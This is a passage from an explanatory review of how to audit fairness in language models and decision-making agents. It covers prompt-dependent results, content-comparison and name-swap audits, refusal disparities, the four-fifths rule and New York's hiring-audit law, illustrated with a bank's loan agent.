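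The framework makes an auditor's moral assumptions explicit but doesn't determine whether they are right. For example, paying for a premium account might justify better service, but the ability to pay depends on wealth. The paper offers a better definition of fairness for text but doesn't make fairness much easier to measure. It reports no new experiment, and rating the benefit of thousands of replies would be expensive.

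### One model, opposite verdicts

After choosing a measure, an auditor still has to choose prompts, and that choice can determine the result. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) used four kinds of prompt to have one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write 3,200 short texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. The table shows the share of texts containing at least one of 12 words associated with stereotypes, such as "submissive", "emotional" or "radical". Each figure comes from 200 texts.

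| Group | Job applicant profile | Story | Workplace incident | Personnel memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 6.5% | 21.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Muslim men | 1.5% | 23.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Christian women | 3.0% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Muslim women | 0.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

An auditor who flagged any rate above 5% would flag every group in the stories and none in the memos. The same auditor would flag only Christian men in the applicant profiles, and only Muslim men and women in the incident reports. More random sampling also raised the rate in stories about Muslim men from 17% to 29%.

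The 5% rule exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it applies to each group's rate and not to the gap between groups. Stories can have high rates for every group, because listed words like "quiet" are common in fiction and the stories were about a quarter longer than the other texts. The gap between the highest and lowest group was 3.5 percentage points for memos, 6 for profiles, 9.5 for stories and 11.5 for incident reports. A rule that flagged gaps above 5 points would have flagged every kind of prompt except memos. The verdict would still depend on the prompt, but incident reports would look worse than stories. Averaged over all four kinds, the gap is only 5.1 points, because different groups had the highest rates under different prompts.

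Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could pick whichever prompts gave the best result. If a developer says a new version is fairer, nobody can check the claim without knowing the prompts and settings used to test both the old and new versions.

The researchers' remedy is a Fairness Card, a standard report to accompany any claim about a generative model's fairness. It has eight parts:

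1. the model or product under test
2. its intended uses
3. the harms the audit covers
4. the groups it compares, including combinations such as Muslim women
5. the test procedure, including prompts, sampling settings and the treatment of refusals
6. the measures and pass marks
7. any corrections and their side effects
8. plans for monitoring after release

For a commercial product, the card must also cover safety filters and other additions to the model, since customers use the whole system.

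A card would show that a developer had tested only personnel memos, but it wouldn't prevent the developer from doing so. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the cards, and they don't test whether cards lead to fairer systems. A bank could limit its own choices by drawing prompts at random from its customers' questions and setting the pass mark before seeing any results.

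### Do standard tests predict realistic use?

Sampling real questions takes more work than running a published bias test. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether published tests give the same answer as more realistic evaluations, looking at gender and occupation in seven models. They call the realistic kind RUTEd evaluation, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

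The researchers took two tasks from standard tests. In one, the model has to work out who "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. The other compares the probabilities of male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is". The three realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imaginary product user, and a short text for people learning English. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per task and used the pronouns to classify each text as male or female.

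They applied three measures, where p_m and p_f are the shares of male and female texts for an occupation:

- **Neutrality** is the average of |p_m − p_f|.
- **Skew** is the average of p_m − p_f.
- **Stereotype** is the average share of texts that match the occupation's majority gender, minus the share that don't.

The ideal score is zero for neutrality, skew and stereotype, but each measure detects something different. Half of the 40 occupations are mostly male and half mostly female. A model that made every character male would score 1 on neutrality and skew but 0 on stereotype, while one that always used each occupation's majority gender would score 1 on neutrality and stereotype but 0 on skew.

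Choosing a model by the standard bias tests was no better than choosing at random for finding the one that was least biased in realistic tasks. Of the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the standard tests, but in only two of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks (three tasks with three measures each). A random choice would have been right in three of the nine on average. The four Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern.

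Results from the realistic tasks also agreed little with one another. The middle-sized Llama was the least biased on neutrality only in the English exercises, and the least biased on skew only in the bedtime stories. So even a realistic test of one use, such as writing bedtime stories, may reveal little about whether a model is fair in another, such as giving loan advice for a bank.

The study used old models, and its nine comparisons among three models are too few to rule out a weak relationship between the tests. Its prompts came from the researchers rather than real users, and it discarded texts without gendered pronouns, so models got no credit for avoiding gender. It also didn't measure harm, such as whether stereotyped stories affect what children think they can become.

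### Comparing what the replies say

Counting pronouns or keywords can't reveal that a chatbot recommends investing to men and saving to women. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, developed a method called FiSCo that compares the content of the replies. For a question about mortgages, it would work as follows:

1. Ask the question ten times with men's names and ten times with women's names, keeping everything else the same.
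2. Have a language model split each reply into claims.
3. For each pair of replies, have the model check which claims in one the other supports, and vice versa. The similarity is the share of all the claims that have support. If one reply has 4 of its 5 claims supported and the other 5 of its 7, the similarity is 9/12, or 0.75.
4. Compare the 100 similarities between the groups with the 90 similarities within them.

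As in the tests for a changed model, the comparison within groups allows for ordinary variation between replies. An average similarity of 0.55 between men's and women's replies is no sign of bias if two men's replies are also only 0.55 similar. FiSCo uses Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages:

t = (average between groups − average within groups) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two sets of similarities, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of pairs. The t-test treats the 190 pairs as independent, but they come from only 20 replies. A permutation test that shuffled the names' group labels among the replies would avoid this assumption.

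When people judged which of two replies was closer in meaning to a third, FiSCo's similarity score matched their choice 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best alternative. In a test of the whole method, FiSCo correctly identified whether two sets of replies came from the same group or different groups 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative. But the groups in this test differed in more than gender, race or age. In one case, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had over ten years of experience. The test shows that FiSCo can detect differences in advice, but not that it can detect subtle bias.

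Xu and colleagues then applied FiSCo to nine models. The share of questions it flagged ranged from 5% for gender with Claude 3 Sonnet to 37% for race with Mistral 7B. Since they used a 5% significance level, chance alone would flag about 5% of questions.

FiSCo also can't distinguish unfair differences from justified ones, or identify which group got the worse advice. A customer aged 60 and one aged 28 should get different answers about retirement savings, and FiSCo would correctly detect the difference. Someone would have to read the replies and decide whether age justified the difference.

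### Refusals are outcomes too

Xu and colleagues discarded replies with fewer than 30 words, as well as incomplete and off-topic ones. This is a reasonable way to clean data for comparing claims, but it would also remove most short refusals. An audit that drops refusals can miss a large difference in service. Suppose two groups each ask a chatbot 100 questions, and it answers 90 from the first group and 60 from the second. If 90% of the answers are useful in both groups, an audit of only the answers would show no difference, even though the first group got 81 useful answers and the second got 54.

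Vladimirova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khorramrouz and Levy, which found that the safety mechanisms of language models refused requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation of the group involved. These differences depend on the request, since Qwen2.5-7B refused almost nothing in the four-prompt experiment.

Selective prediction can have the same effect. If a bank's chatbot is less confident when customers write in a dialect, a single confidence threshold will withhold more answers from those customers. Lowering the threshold for them would lead to fewer refusals but probably more wrong answers. The bank therefore needs to count useful answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each group, because a refusal is worse than a useful answer but may be better than a wrong one.

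Equal refusal rates don't guarantee equal service. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice on behalf of eight groups defined by age, gender and whether the person was an immigrant. Neither model refused any of the 30 requests for any group. But GPT-4 used nearly twice as many hedging words, such as "might", with younger men born in the United States as with older women born there.

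This evidence is weak. The researchers compared every pair of groups on four measures for both models, making 224 comparisons, and chance alone could make about 11 of them significant at the 5% level. They didn't correct for this, and they describe their findings as exploratory. Hedging is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the advice was right, because a cautious reply is worse service if the advice is sound but better if it is doubtful.

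## Do discrimination audits by name-swapping work on agents that act?

Fairness is hard to measure in generated text partly because the text often contains no decision about anyone. An agent that screens loan files or job applications does make decisions, so an auditor can use a method that economists developed to test human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers matched résumés under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. A bank could run a similar test, which researchers call a counterfactual audit, by copying a loan file, changing only the applicant's name, and submitting each version to its agent separately. If the decisions differ consistently across many files, the names must be the cause.

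This audit transfers to agents more easily than separation and sufficiency do, because it needs only the decisions, not the true outcomes. Each file serves as its own control. The auditor also assigns the groups, so the bank doesn't need demographic records. But the audit detects only unfairness triggered by names. An agent that ignores names could still reject people from certain postcodes, and the audit would miss this because both copies of a file have the same postcode.

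### The four-fifths rule and New York's audits

Employment regulators in the United States have traditionally compared real applicants. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer interviews 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold.

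New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish ratios of this kind. It covers hiring and promotion but not lending. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). They apply, roughly, to any automated tool whose score, ranking or recommendation counts for more than any other factor in the decision:

- An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year.
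- The audit must compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, it compares the share of each group that scores above the median.
- The auditor must use data on real applicants, unless there is too little for a statistically significant audit.
- The employer must publish the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

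The audit provisions set no minimum ratio, so a low ratio doesn't by itself stop an employer from using the tool. The ratios can be unstable for small groups. In one of the rule's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, compared with 52.2% of white men, a ratio of 0.79. If one more woman had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out a group this small (under 2% of the data) but has to justify doing so.

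New York City's enforcement has been weak, and the federal four-fifths rule may not last. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to ASE's *What’s New at the EEOC*, the Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026 that federal guidelines on disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group even without intent) are unconstitutional. The National Law Review reported in July that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed abolishing the report from which New York's rule takes its race and sex categories.

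Because a name-swap audit uses altered or invented applications, it normally can't replace the audit that New York requires. But it gives better evidence about causes, because the matched applications have the same qualifications. A low ratio among real applicants may reflect differences in their qualifications.

### Realistic details change the result

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which candidates to interview, using real résumés from information technology workers with the names changed to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With bare prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

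The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, even though the prompt still included the instructions against bias. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With details about Meta, the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6 to 9 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

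An 11-point gap in interview rates breaches the four-fifths rule only when the rates are low enough. Rates of 90% and 79% give a ratio of 0.88, which passes, but rates of 50% and 39% give 0.78, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

It isn't clear why the added details had this effect. Meta's description contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing them left the gaps about as large. Having the models reason before answering eliminated the gap with Meta's details, but it returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. An agent that passes an audit could therefore become biased after someone edits its prompt, much as the choice of prompt can reverse the result of an audit of generated text.

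The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Deleting names wouldn't be enough to prevent the bias. When the researchers added a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

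A change inside the model worked better than instructions. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on invented scenarios about people of different races. The difference between the average activations for two groups, after some rescaling, gave them a direction u that represents race. They then edited every activation v as the model read a résumé:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

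where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If those positions are 1 and 3, the edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction and leaves the rest of it unchanged. They did the same for gender.

The gaps fell below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. The edit also reduced the bias from college affiliations, although the researchers had derived the edit from different cues. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A bank would need access to the model's activations to make this edit, and commercial services seldom provide it. The study measured whether groups got equal treatment, but not whether the best candidates got interviews.

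### How much difference would chance produce?

A model can give different answers to the same application, so two decisions may differ even if the name had no influence. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. The models judged invented profiles for hiring, lending and emergency-room triage. Each profile appeared under six names, one male and one female for each of three groups (Black, white and Hispanic). The models gave a yes-or-no decision and a score, such as a rating from 0 to 100 for a job candidate.

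An early draft of the study made a mistake that other auditors could easily make. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores with the gap between two scores for an identical application. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which the researchers took as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six scores will usually be further apart than two scores, even if names have no effect.

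To see how much further, consider any value x on the scale. It lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k are below it or all k are above it. If F(x) is the probability of a score at or below x, these two cases have probabilities F(x)ᵏ and (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding up the remaining probability over all values of x gives the average spread:

average spread of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx.

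If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gap between the highest and lowest averages 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, or 2.25 times as much. If σ is 4 points, two identical calls differ by 4.5 points on average, and scores under six names spread over an average of 10.1 points even without bias. Chance therefore accounts for nearly all of the 2.4 ratio in the early draft.

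Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves a weak candidate 10% of the time at random, two calls disagree 18% of the time, but six calls include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

The corrected measure divides the spread over six names by the spread expected from six identical calls. Morla and colleagues also ran a permutation test on the group averages, shuffling the group labels within each profile. This test can detect a difference that recurs across profiles, even one too small to widen the spread noticeably.

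The study reports 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions. The spread was clearly wider than chance would produce in only two, and neither had a consistent ordering of the groups. Four others, all in hiring and shown in the table, did have a consistent ordering after a correction for the number of tests. The impact ratio is the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's.

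| Model and instruction | Spread relative to chance | Impact ratio | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, decide directly | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, decide directly | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| Claude Fable, imagine a panel | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet, imagine a panel | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.042 |

In all four cases, candidates with white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. Karvonen and Marks found a gap in the same direction, which is the opposite of what name-swap audits usually set out to find. The result isn't firm, because each group had only five names. In one combination that just missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest, with a gap of 4.5 points.

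Only one of the 34 combinations fell below the four-fifths line. Claude Sonnet approved 50% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. With two calls for each of 24 profiles, those rates correspond to 24 and 31 approvals out of 48. One more approval for white men's names would have raised the ratio of the two rates above 0.80.

The study also can't rule out moderate effects. With 24 profiles and two calls per name, it had a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8σ in one group's scores, but only a 66% chance of detecting one of 0.5σ. The researchers recommend using 36 profiles and three calls per name to detect the smaller shift reliably, or 648 calls for six groups.

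### An agent benchmark without agents

AgentFairBench gets every decision from a single model call and runs no tools, so despite its name, it doesn't test agents that act over several steps. In one condition, the model simulates a debate between an advocate and a skeptical reviewer. In another, it can request one more piece of information, such as a reference check, but it receives nothing and has to decide anyway. Disparities didn't grow steadily from the simplest condition to the most elaborate, but this is weak evidence about real agents because the conditions differed only in their instructions.

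Requests for information are worth auditing separately from final decisions. If a bank's agent approves two groups equally often but asks one of them for more payslips, an audit of final decisions would miss that extra burden. In AgentFairBench's hiring test, the most thoroughly tested model requested more information for 8% to 17% of candidates, depending on the group, though chance could explain the differences.

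### What a name signals

Changing an applicant's name changes more than their apparent race. Morla and colleagues had ten volunteers rate the study's 30 names with no profile attached. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also rated the Black-coded names as lower in social status 56% of the time, and never did so for the white-coded names. They assumed that people with the Hispanic-coded names were foreign-born 95% of the time, and they found the Black-coded names less familiar than the others.

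White men's names ranked second from last for ease of pronunciation, which might explain part of their result. The hardest name to pronounce was Geoffrey Schroeder. When the researchers left out everyone with that surname, white men's names still scored lowest in three of the four significant results, so pronunciation is probably not the whole explanation.

None of these associations should affect a loan decision, so a bank can know that something is wrong without separating them. But it needs to separate them to choose a repair, because an edit that removes race from a model's activations might not help if the model is reacting to an unfamiliar name.

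### Playing a person and judging a person

Some studies of biased actions have the model play a person instead of making a decision about one. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had six models write personas of a given gender, race or political ideology, with 100 per group. Each model then chose what the personas would do in four situations, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood, or whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

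The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of each choice. They compared it with gaps simulated for the same number of groups, which avoids the error in AgentFairBench's early draft. Nearly all the persona simulations had significant gaps, mostly in the same direction as differences between real groups but much larger. The researchers also asked the models directly which group was most likely to make a given choice. More advanced models showed less bias in these answers but more in their personas' actions.

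Like stereotypes in generated stories, these gaps show how a model portrays groups, not how it treats people. If its female personas evacuate more often than its male ones, the simulation could mislead a city planning for floods, but the model hasn't denied any woman a service. The method may also encourage stereotypes, because the model wrote each persona for the situation, including how likely that person would be to evacuate. Biased portrayals matter to a bank that tests a new app on simulated customers, but to find out whether its agent treats loan applicants equally, the bank needs to vary the applicant.

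*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the persona method to everyday activities such as ordering lunch or caring for a feverish child. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios and played 20 personas from each group. The atlas contains 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, only 25% of very conservative personas completed the census online, while all personas in the other political groups did. In almost half of the scenarios, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice.

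The size of the atlas doesn't show how common such differences are, because the researchers searched for them. If a scenario produced no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could try again up to three times, with feedback on the gap's size and p-value. With four independent attempts at a 5% significance level, a model with no bias would produce at least one false positive 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of the time. The search covered 804 combinations of an activity and a demographic category, so chance alone could produce as many as 149 cases. The feedback could raise the number further by steering GPT-5.4 towards scenarios where the groups' results differ. To estimate prevalence, the researchers would have to draw scenarios at random and keep them all.

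Most of the cases probably aren't flukes. Alexander and colleagues reran 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' relative order reappeared in 93% and 94% of cases. But these models played the same personas as GPT-5.4, so they may have been responding to stereotypes already in the descriptions.

The researchers also recruited 500 people to compare pairs of cases and choose which case in each pair more deserved a review. On repeated pairs, participants made the same choice only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some accepted a difference because it matched a stereotype they held. One participant thought it fitting that female personas would set off a siren rather than face a stranger at the door. A bank could use such a panel to find cases it had overlooked, but shouldn't rely on one to decide which differences are harmless.

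Biased portrayal can turn into biased treatment when an agent acts on a user's behalf. In the atlas, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as online forms, less often than white, Black and Asian personas did (40% versus 57%). Alexander and colleagues point out that an agent that assumed its user had the same preference might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber without getting a written estimate. The user would have fewer records to support a complaint or a refund. The study didn't test deployed agents, which may have to infer a user's background and usually know more about the user's actual preferences.

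### Differences that build up over a task

Small differences at each step could become large by the end of a task. Suppose a loan agent makes ten checks, and files from one group pass each check 98% of the time, compared with 95% for another group. The ratio of the pass rates at each check is 0.97, which would worry few auditors. But if the checks are independent and one failure ends the application, 82% of the first group and 60% of the second pass all ten, and the ratio falls to 0.73. Differences could also cancel out, for example if a later check corrects an earlier mistake.

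AgentFairBench tests single calls, so it can't show which of these happens in practice, and Alexander and colleagues leave accumulation across tasks to future work. Morla and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which several agents scored credit applications together. The system developed a bias that couldn't be attributed to any one agent. This supports testing the complete system, but a simulation doesn't show how large such effects are in real lending.

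A bank could test its own agent on whole loan files in a sandbox, a copy of its systems that sends nothing to customers. The simulated credit bureau should return the same record under every name, or the bank might mistake a difference in the records for bias in the agent. In a separate test, the bank could use the bureau's real search, which might find the wrong person more often for some names.

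Once two runs diverge, their later steps are no longer matched, so the bank should compare whole files, including approvals, interest rates, refusals, referrals to staff and requests for documents. It would also need to run each file several times under the same name to measure how much the results vary by chance.
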